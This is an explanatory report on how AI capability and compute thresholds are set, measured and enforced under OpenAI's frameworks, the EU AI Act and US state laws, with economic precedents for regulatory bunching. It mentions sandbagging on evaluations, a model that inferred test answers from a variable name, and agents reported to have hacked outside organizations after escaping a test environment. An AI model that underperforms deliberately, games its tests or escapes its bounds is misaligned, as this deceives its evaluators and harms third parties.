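# AI Systems Just Below a Capability Threshold: How Governance Treats Them and What It Could Do

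## What capability thresholds are and how a model can fall just below one

A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a law or company policy calls for stronger protections around an AI model. OpenAI treats a score of 80% on a biology troubleshooting test as a sign that a model may have reached the threshold. In September 2026, it reported that its model GPT-6 Sol had scored 79.2%. OpenAI applied the stronger protections anyway, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which gives the figures in an appendix.

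Companies and governments set capability thresholds in advance partly because a finished model is hard to judge impartially. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung observe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk is acceptable. Protections against biological or cyber attacks also take time and money to build, so developers need to know early what will trigger them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, includes this argument in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). A developer usually sets out its thresholds in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links levels of capability to safeguards. Of the twelve such policies counted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine had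 capability thresholds.

### From a feared harm to a duty

The fear that someone will misuse a model leads to a duty to protect it through six linked elements: a harm scenario, a capability threshold, a test, a cutoff score, a decision and a set of safeguards. OpenAI's rules for biology include all six, and each can fail in a different way.

A harm scenario is a path by which a person using the model, or the model acting alone, could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For OpenAI's High level in biology, the scenario is a novice using the model to make a known biological or chemical weapon. Koessler and colleagues think it is extremely difficult to map every path to harm for a general-purpose technology, and they expect companies to begin with a few key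 scenarios. A model could then be far below every threshold and still be dangerous in a way that none of the scenarios cover. They also think thresholds can be too strict, because companies have mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm is.

The capability threshold restates the scenario as a description of what the model can do. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found a qualifier such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" in all the current thresholds it surveyed, and concluded that developers must still use their own judgment about how much help is too much. Developers also use different baselines. OpenAI measures against 2021 and Anthropic against the online resources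 of 2023, while Amazon and Meta use whatever else is available now. If the baseline moves with the technology, each new model may look only slightly more dangerous than the last, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that this can gradually normalize risks that people would once have refused. The same paper finds that many thresholds don't specify which users count, which matters because a hacking tool that does little for a novice may help an expert a great deal.

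Nobody can check the threshold directly by letting novices try to build weapons. Developers therefore run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm. OpenAI assumes that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main things a novice lacks, so it tests for that skill. OpenAI and the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the test that GPT-6 Sol narrowly failed, which has 60 multiple-choice questions about obscure practical knowledge and troubleshooting.

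A stand-in like this can understate or overstate a model's ability. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions, which lowers their scores when refusals count as wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model than Sol, scored 63.3% on the same 60 questions, but 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, so the scoring rule determined which side of the 80% line it fell on. Evaluators can avoid this problem by testing a helpful-only model, a version without the refusal training. A test can also overstate ability by leaking information about its answers. In an evaluation of protein binding, some interim versions of Astra inferred how many correct answers each question had from the name of a variable in the test software.

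OpenAI compares a model's test result with a cutoff score, which it calls an "indicative threshold". For the 60 questions, the cutoff is 80%, the score from giving the most common expert answer to each one. For a test on published laboratory protocols, it is 54%, the 80th percentile among 19 scientists with PhDs; for a test on unpublished protocols, it is 36.4%, based on a panel of 12. Both protocol cutoffs depend on which scientists were on the panel. For three newer tests, aimed at the higher level that OpenAI calls Critical, the company admits that setting a cutoff "is difficult", and its preliminary figures draw on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Cutoffs of this kind reflect how well experts answer questions, and the Frontier Model Forum lists the relation between test performance and actual risk among the field's open questions.

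At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, then reviews the results. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The scores inform that decision but don't determine it. GPT-6 Sol was under the cutoff on two of the four biology tests, and OpenAI still treated it as High. When scores stay below their cutoffs, the group may also conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further. Its members work for the company that would otherwise have to pay for the safeguards.

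Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model: refusals, classifiers that block dangerous requests, monitoring, limits on access, and protection of the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. Under OpenAI's framework, a High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. Safeguards can also work badly. In OpenAI's tests of severe biology prompts, without the extra filters that protect its products, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 99.8%. Both models were classified High, so an outsider can learn little from the classification alone about how well a model is protected.

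### Compute, capability and cutoff scores

The chain includes a capability threshold, stated in words, and a cutoff score, stated in numbers. Some laws add a compute threshold earlier in the chain. This is the amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), at which legal duties begin. The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25 FLOP.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend basing thresholds on training computation, though computation is harmless in itself. They argue that more training computation has tended to produce more capable models. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts and calculate it easily afterwards, and outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it without learning trade secrets. Because computation costs money, the rule also spares small firms. But the amount of computation isn't a good measure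 of danger. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use it as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, and to base the choice of safeguards mostly on more precise measures such as capability tests.

The Frontier Model Forum compares compute thresholds with capability thresholds and with risk thresholds, which limit the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Compute is easy to measure, but compute thresholds can miss small dangerous models and overwhelm evaluators with large harmless ones. Risk thresholds connect most directly to what society cares about. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators can set this limit because aircraft have a long record of well-understood failures. AI has no comparable record, so estimates of its risk are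 poor. The Forum also describes Meta's outcome-based thresholds, under which the developer asks whether its model would uniquely enable a particular catastrophe.

The Forum concludes that capability thresholds are an effective compromise, because they track risk more closely than compute does and are easier to measure than risk itself. The Forum's members are the companies that the thresholds bind, but Koessler and colleagues, writing from a research center, reach a similar conclusion. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. The Forum leaves open the harder problem of how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

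That problem is sharpest near the threshold, partly because "just below" means something different for each kind of threshold. A training run can fall short of a compute threshold by a measurable number of operations. But a capability threshold is a written description of an ability, so only scores on the tests for it can fall short by a number of points. When a developer reports that a model is just under a capability threshold, it means either that a score fell short of a cutoff or that experts looked for the described ability and found only part of it. OpenAI made the second kind of judgment about GPT-5.6 Sol, which found bugs and the building blocks of exploits in the browsers Chromium and Firefox but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own.

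### What a near miss can mean

A near-miss model is one whose measured value is below a threshold by less than the measurement's uncertainty, or by less than the model could plausibly gain after release. A score of 79.2% against a cutoff of 80%, for example, could arise in four different situations.

The model may actually be below the threshold. In that case, it lacks the dangerous ability, a better test would confirm this, and extra safeguards would add little protection.

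A model can also score below a threshold when its actual capability is above it. This can happen by chance in a short test, or because of weak elicitation. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, computation or fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). The difference between what a test found and what people with more skill or funding could get the model to do is called the elicitation gap. Another possible cause is sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms or its developer arranges for it to. OpenAI regards any one-time attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, which implies that a score slightly below the threshold doesn't establish that the model is below it.

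A model can also test below the threshold and cross it later without any change by its developer, because users connect it to new tools, find better ways of prompting it, or fine-tune it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can raise capability by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. If an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, crosses the threshold this way, the developer cannot take back the release. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment when a change such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing weights means the old one no longer reasonably applies. But according to a footnote, models derived from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. That default is sensible for a model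 far below the threshold, but it offers little protection with a near miss, because even a small increase in capability would take the model over.

Finally, the developer may have deliberately kept the model below the threshold, by training with slightly less computation or by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. This is not necessarily harmful. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who cuts computation to avoid a compute threshold generally ends up with a less capable and therefore less risky model, although they accept that better algorithms gradually weaken the link between computation and capability.

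### Why near misses are normal

Capability tends to rise gradually from one model to the next, but the duties attached to a threshold all begin when a model crosses it. A company that releases models every few months should expect some of them to be too close to a threshold for its tests to show whether they have crossed it.

OpenAI's models went through that zone in cybersecurity in the summer of 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol went to a limited set of trusted organizations on June 26, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The model was below the Critical level, but OpenAI cited the limits of its benchmarks as one reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development, and was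 pausing internal work with the model that did not yet meet tighter security rules. By September 1, OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* placed the model at the Critical level.

The problem can recur after one model has crossed the threshold. Three weeks later, OpenAI released information on GPT-6 Sol, Astra's less capable sibling, and classed it below Critical. On a test of exploiting recently disclosed software flaws, Sol succeeded at most 5.5% of the time, while Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, so Sol was not just below the threshold on that measure. But a developer with a family of models of different strengths will keep producing models that could fall just below it. If small differences flip the classification back and forth, the remedy from engineering is hysteresis, a rule that makes a category harder to leave than to enter.

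The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has its signatories define at least one risk tier that the model has not reached, so a model covered by the Code will almost certainly have another threshold above it.

### Who pays for a mistake

A false negative classes a model as below a threshold when it is above it, and a false positive does the reverse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out, about thresholds that trigger audits, that different parties will tolerate the two errors differently. The errors affect different people. A false positive costs the developer money and causes delay. It also affects ordinary users, since cautious models refuse legitimate requests. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Sol wrongly refused 3.6% of harmless biology prompts, up from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A false negative mainly affects the people an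 attack would hurt, most of whom had no part in the decision. The developer usually makes that decision, and it bears the effects of a false positive immediately but may never bear most of the harm from a false negative.

Developers can counter that imbalance in two ways. A safety margin is a distance below the threshold within which the developer treats a model as if it might have crossed. Precautionary classification means applying the safeguards of a higher level because nobody can rule that level out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to "appropriate safety margins" and reports that it has sometimes treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they were. A developer that applied these measures without limit would class nearly every model as dangerous, and the threshold would no longer separate models by risk. OpenAI left some room for correction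 when it classified Astra's biology capabilities. The model scored above the cutoffs on three of four tests, two of which may have become too easy to be informative. The company classed it as High as a precaution and added that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

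## Compute thresholds and the model trained with slightly less

Counting the operations used to train a model is easier than judging how much the model could help a novice build a weapon. But a developer has to decide which operations to count, and a model slightly below a compute threshold may have had one less day of training than a model slightly above it. European Union officials can decide to treat an individual model as if it were on the other side of the threshold, while California relies on the compute count alone.

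### The EU threshold at 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act has two levels of duty for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 51, the heavier level applies to models "with systemic risk", which include those with "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to establish directly, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The consolidated text of July 2026, which includes that summer's amendments, keeps the figure.

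The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what each level involves. They don't bind developers, but the Commission, the EU's executive, bases its enforcement on them. The lower level covers models trained with at least roughly 10^23 FLOP that generate language, or images or video from text. Their developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The developer of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A developer that trains a model with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP must therefore document how it made the model, but does not have to test whether the model is dangerous.

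The contrast is greater for free and open-source models. Below the threshold, their developers are exempt from the documentation duties and need only provide the copyright policy and the summary of training content. They lose this exemption once a model counts as posing systemic risk. So developers of open-weight models just below the threshold have the fewest duties, even though their models, unlike closed ones, cannot be withdrawn after release.

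Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the compute threshold, or after it learns that the model will. Developers allocate computation well before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking its actual and expected use of computation for the rest of the model's life, because its own later fine-tuning counts toward the same total. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) also favor notification when a developer commits resources to pre-training. They ask for more clarity on how certain a developer must be that its model will cross the threshold, which matters far more for a company planning to use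 96% of the threshold than for one planning to use five times as much as the threshold.

A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer has the burden of proof, and the heavier duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Citing safeguards won't help, because the Commission holds that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. A better argument is that the model is no longer among the most advanced. The standard rises as the leading models improve, and the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. The developer of a mediocre model slightly over the threshold could therefore have a reasonable case for removing it from the systemic-risk category.

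### Designating a model below the line

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Recital 111 of the Act describes this power as a complement to the threshold that covers models with equivalent capabilities or impact. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider: the number of parameters, the training data, the computation, the kinds of input and output, results on benchmarks and other evaluations (including autonomy and access to tools), the model's reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end-users. The Act presumes that a model has a high market impact once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

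Some of these criteria measure popularity, which is weak evidence of whether a model could help with a weapon. They make more sense for risks that grow with use, such as bias in a widely used model, an example from *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research service. The evaluations matter more for more dangerous abilities. The Commission acknowledged in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Its guidance on AI agents adds that autonomy or tool use can decide whether a model is designated. Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining results from many benchmarks into a simple measure of general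 capability, which could identify an advanced model without counting its training operations.

Under Article 51, a model that matches the most advanced ones has high-impact capabilities however little computation went into it, and so belongs in the stricter category. But according to the guidelines, developers currently have to notify the Commission only if their model crosses the compute threshold or if they substantially modify a model that already has high-impact capabilities. An exceptionally efficient model just under the threshold could therefore legally belong in the stricter category without its developer having to tell the Commission, and officials would have to find it themselves. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026.

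The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the compute threshold. The rules on designation have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's main enforcement powers began only on August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October on an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. That case concerns whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, not the compute threshold. A designation should eventually become public, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk.

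### How developers count training computation

As a general rule, the European Commission wants developers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training examples written by a model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation used to generate all 100 counts. A developer that merges existing models must add up the computation that went into each one.

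Developers don't have to count the computation used for safety testing, for failed experiments that only taught the researchers something, or for training auxiliary models such as reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They can also leave out the computation used to train the parent model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. This exclusion is important near the threshold because a small model can acquire much of the ability of a parent that took 10^26 FLOP to train, without its developer counting any of that training. The computation the parent uses to write private training examples does count, but it is usually small by comparison.

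The guidelines describe two ways to make the estimate. One starts from the hardware: multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually achieved. The other starts from the model. For many large language models, the total is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token, and four more to work out how each parameter should change.

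For a model with 100 billion parameters and 16 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^13, or 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 4% under the EU threshold. Under the guidelines, a developer may report an estimate that it believes to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure, so the actual total could be anywhere from about 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. With that margin, the actual total could exceed the threshold for any reported figure above about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

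The 30% tolerance only describes how accurate the developer's estimate has to be. It doesn't raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25, because the presumption depends on the computation the developer actually used. Still, a developer that honestly arrives at 9.6 × 10^24 has no duty to notify anyone, only to document its assumptions and keep monitoring. A small error in those assumptions could change the result. Under the hardware method, about 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 50% of peak speed would need 28 days for this training run. If they had actually run at just over 52% for those 28 days, the model would be over the threshold.

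Choosing the wrong number of parameters can cause a far larger error. The formula in the guidelines is for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, but many recent models use only a fraction of theirs for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that V3 had 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The active parameters are the right ones to use here, and with them the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Using all the parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

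The 4% gap in the example, 4 × 10^23 FLOP, can also close after the main training run. Training on about 670 billion more tokens would use it up. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, would use it up faster. If the developer generates ten private answers for each one it trains on, the model crosses the threshold after training on about 150 billion tokens of selected answers.

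### When someone else adds the training

The guidelines apply a different rule if another company does the extra training. That company takes on a developer's duties only if its modification is significant, and the indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that this will happen only "in exceptional circumstances". The duties then cover only the modification.

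For the model trained with 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the original compute is 3.2 × 10^24. A company that fine-tunes it with another 10^24 FLOP brings the total to 1.06 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, but adds only about a tenth of the original compute. The company isn't the provider of a new model under the one-third test, and the original developer didn't do the extra work, so possibly nobody has the heavier duties. The Commission could still argue that the modification changed the model significantly, since the one-third test is only indicative, or it could use its power of designation.

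The rule produces a stranger result if the original developer keeps its training computation secret. When a modifier can't know or estimate the figure, the guidelines substitute a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model already in the systemic-risk category, and a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for any other general-purpose model. A company modifying the near-miss model in the example would therefore become a provider after using about a hundredth of the computation it could use if it knew the original total.

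### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 (2025) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates also have combined annual revenue above $500 million, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

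Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, update it annually and report their risk assessments to the state (ZwillGen, 2025). A company with $490 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations must therefore publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it does not need to publish a framework.

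Even fewer duties apply to a model just under the compute threshold. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^25 operations by the formula. SB 53 imposes no frontier-model duties for that model, however rich its developer is. The state can't designate it individually, and the statute has no counterpart to the EU's detailed rules on counting compute, its 30% tolerance, or its one-third rule. Read literally, the definition could make a company a frontier developer if its fine-tuning, however small, takes another company's model from slightly below 10^26 operations to slightly above.

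The legislature knew the threshold would miss some dangerous models. It found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. In the meantime, company policy can cover some of the gap. The scope of one OpenAI framework follows the legal compute thresholds, so an OpenAI model just under a threshold would fall outside it. The model would still be covered by OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*, which does not depend on those thresholds, but OpenAI can change its own policies.

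New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations and takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. A company just below the revenue line is exempt from those duties even if its model is far above the compute threshold, and a company above the revenue line is exempt if its largest model used slightly less than 10^26 operations.

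Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. A company that falls just outside that class therefore gains more in Illinois than in California, because it avoids the audits as well as the work of writing and following a framework.

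Federal law could still override these statutes. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York had opened registration for developers by November.

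### Why computation predicts capability less well than it did

All these thresholds are based on the assumption that a model trained with less computation will usually be less capable. This is still a good assumption for models built in the same way at the same time, but it holds less well across years and training methods.

One reason is that developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Ho and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a 4% reduction takes about two weeks, so the model in the example could match one trained at the threshold two weeks earlier. Over the 28 months between the AI Act's entry into force in August 2024 and December 2026,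 the same rate would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 11, or between 4 and almost 50 across the plausible range.

Those figures may exaggerate how much small models have gained. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured progress came from changes that help mainly at large scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If so, a compute threshold becomes outdated more slowly than the eight-month figure suggests, at least for models far below it. The finding is less reassuring about models just below the threshold, because they are also large.

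Reinforcement learning has weakened the link further. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 mainly through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 39.2% for V3, and roughly matched OpenAI's o1. The company later said this additional training cost $294,000, about 5% of what it had reported for V3. This is a problem for the one-third rule, because a different company that did the same work on V3 would have doubled the model's score on that test and remained far below the amount at which the Commission expects a modification to matter.

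DeepSeek also used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1, to fine-tune smaller models from other developers. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the same competition, ahead of OpenAI's o1-mini at 63.6%. For that small model, neither the EU count nor the formula would include the compute used to train R1. The result shows that an ability can be transferred to a smaller model with little additional compute, although a single mathematics test is weak evidence about weapons or hacking, and distilled models can be weaker outside the areas their examples cover.

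A model can also perform better after training if its user lets it compute for longer before answering. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of visual reasoning puzzles in an efficient setting and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. The model's training was the same in both cases, so a training compute threshold would treat them identically. A model just below the threshold may therefore outperform one above it if its user pays for much more computation.

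Developers have shifted their spending accordingly. Epoch AI argued in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5, though more capable, probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, as companies would soon scale up post-training too. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 32 billion active parameters, trained on roughly 30 trillion tokens in two stages. The formula puts it at about 6 × 10^24 FLOP before reinforcement learning, well under the EU line and less than a tenth of the American one. This is an estimate from Moonshot's published figures, but an error of 30% would not bring the model to either threshold. Moonshot reported that the model scored above leading American models on some tests of tool use.

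### Is a compute threshold still worth having?

Heim and Koessler's case for using computation as a first filter holds if the most capable models tend to use a lot of it and the filter doesn't burden too many other models, even if computation is only loosely linked to capability.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that greater efficiency lets small developers reach abilities that used to require a large budget, but also helps the largest developers. The biggest spenders will therefore probably discover a dangerous ability first. A compute threshold would catch their models, giving governments some warning before cheaper models caught up.

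The usefulness of this warning depends on how long it lasts and what happens when it ends. Epoch AI found in *Frontier AI Performance Becomes Accessible on Consumer Hardware Within a Year* (2025) that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card were matching the best models from about a year earlier. A year may be enough to fix software flaws that a new model can find, but it is probably too short to build defenses against new biological weapons. When a model below the threshold catches up, its developer still has only the lighter duties, or none.

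Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She considered the relation between computation and risk too uncertain and fast-changing for a fixed number to identify the dangerous models. In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger model released a year earlier. By the formula, Llama 3 8B used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 4 × 10^24, five times as much. Hooker favored thresholds that are updated as the field changes and an index that combines several measures of risk. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, similarly criticizes the AI Act for relying on a single quantity when the law otherwise tries not to depend on any particular technology.

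Hooker's example shows that computation is a poor way to rank models from different years, but not that a small model will be the first to acquire a dangerous ability, which would defeat the argument about warning time. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is a bigger problem for defenders of thresholds, because DeepSeek and Moonshot came close to the leading models within months while using less computation than the EU threshold. Heim and Koessler's position can accommodate this if somebody examines the models that fall below the threshold. The Commission has the legal power to do so, and could start with models reported at between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP if developers had to disclose those figures to it without being asked, which they currently don't. California's statute provides for no such examination, so the compute threshold alone decides which models it covers.

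## Building models to stay under a line

A model may have been trained with 96% of the EU's compute threshold by chance, or its developer may have decided that using more compute wasn't worth the legal duties that came with reaching the threshold. Economists have studied this kind of choice for years in other industries, because many laws start to apply when a company reaches a certain size.

### The economics of a notch

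A notch is a point where a small increase in size brings a jump in cost. Suppose that a developer, if there were no law, would train its model with x* operations, a little over a threshold T. Let V(x) be the profit from a model trained with x operations, before any legal duties, and let C be the cost of those duties, including staff, testing and delay. The developer does better by stopping at the threshold if

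V(x*) − V(T) < C

The left side is the value lost by shrinking the model. If, to use invented numbers, a model trained with 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP would earn $500 million and one trained with 10^25 would earn $498 million, shrinking costs $2 million. That is worth it to avoid duties costing $5 million. A developer planning a model three times the size of the threshold might lose $100 million by shrinking, so it would accept the duties. The developers who shrink their models because of a notch are therefore mostly those who would otherwise have landed slightly above it. A small cut in size costs them almost nothing because profit changes slowly near its peak.

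If many companies make this calculation, there will be unusually many just below the line and unusually few just above it. Economists call this bunching, and they can use it to estimate what a regulation costs. For the largest company that still chooses to shrink, the loss from shrinking equals the cost of the duties. Alvero applies this condition to banks.

### French firms and American banks

In France, many labor laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. In *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate how costly these laws are. They added the laws to a standard economic model in which abler managers run larger firms, and estimated that a cost equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor would produce the firm sizes seen in the data. An earlier version of the paper put the loss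 to the economy at less than 1% of GDP if wages can adjust freely, but more than 5% if they can't fall. In both cases, workers were the main losers and small firms the main winners.

The American evidence allows a better check on other explanations. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 imposed new rules on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and stricter ones above $50 billion. The rules at the lower line include annual stress tests whose results a bank must publish, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog. *Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) used 19 years of bank reports to estimate that crossing $10 billion cost a bank 0.41% of annual profit. A summary from Columbia Business School puts the figure at 0.52% for $50 billion. Banks bunched below both lines only after the act passed, and they didn't bunch below $20 billion or $40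 billion, where no new rules began, so a general preference for round numbers can't explain the pattern. The estimated costs were also well below what the banks themselves had reported, so an AI developer's own estimate of what a threshold will cost it may also be too high.

Companies that bunch just below a threshold may still plan to cross it later. Vincent Hui, a bank consultant, told The MReport that banks may be waiting to cross while they prepare for the extra expense. An AI developer that held a model just under a threshold while it built the required safeguards would be doing roughly what regulators want.

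Nobody can yet run a convincing version of this test on AI models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) counted only about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. Many developers don't publish their training computation, and the EU's 30% tolerance for estimates would make any cluster below the threshold harder to detect. Three or four models just under the threshold would therefore be weak evidence that developers were trying to stay below it.

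### Nvidia's chips for China

The closest technical precedent comes from chip export controls, where the designer's purpose is well documented. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Interconnect speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together.

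Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip for the Chinese market, and later with the H800, based on the faster H100. It lowered the A800's interconnect speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second without changing the chip's processing performance. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that this was legal. But the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) believed such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

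In October 2023, a year after the first rule, BIS dropped interconnect speed as a criterion. It kept the performance limit of 4,800, measured by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processes. The A800 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992, so the change put it over the limit.

According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS also wanted to stop companies from getting around the rule by buying many smaller chips that would together match the restricted ones. It therefore added a limit on performance density, which is the performance figure divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A data center chip now needed a license if it scored at least 1,600 on performance and at least 5.92 on density. Cutting a modern chip in half halves its performance but leaves its density about the same. To get under the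 density limit, a designer has to reduce the chip's performance per square millimeter, which wastes expensive silicon.

The new rule covered the A800 and H800, and Digitimes reported that it might also affect Intel's Gaudi 2. BIS set a lighter requirement for some gaming chips, including Nvidia's RTX 4090, and for data center chips just below the main limits. Exporters of these chips had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a license, according to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*.

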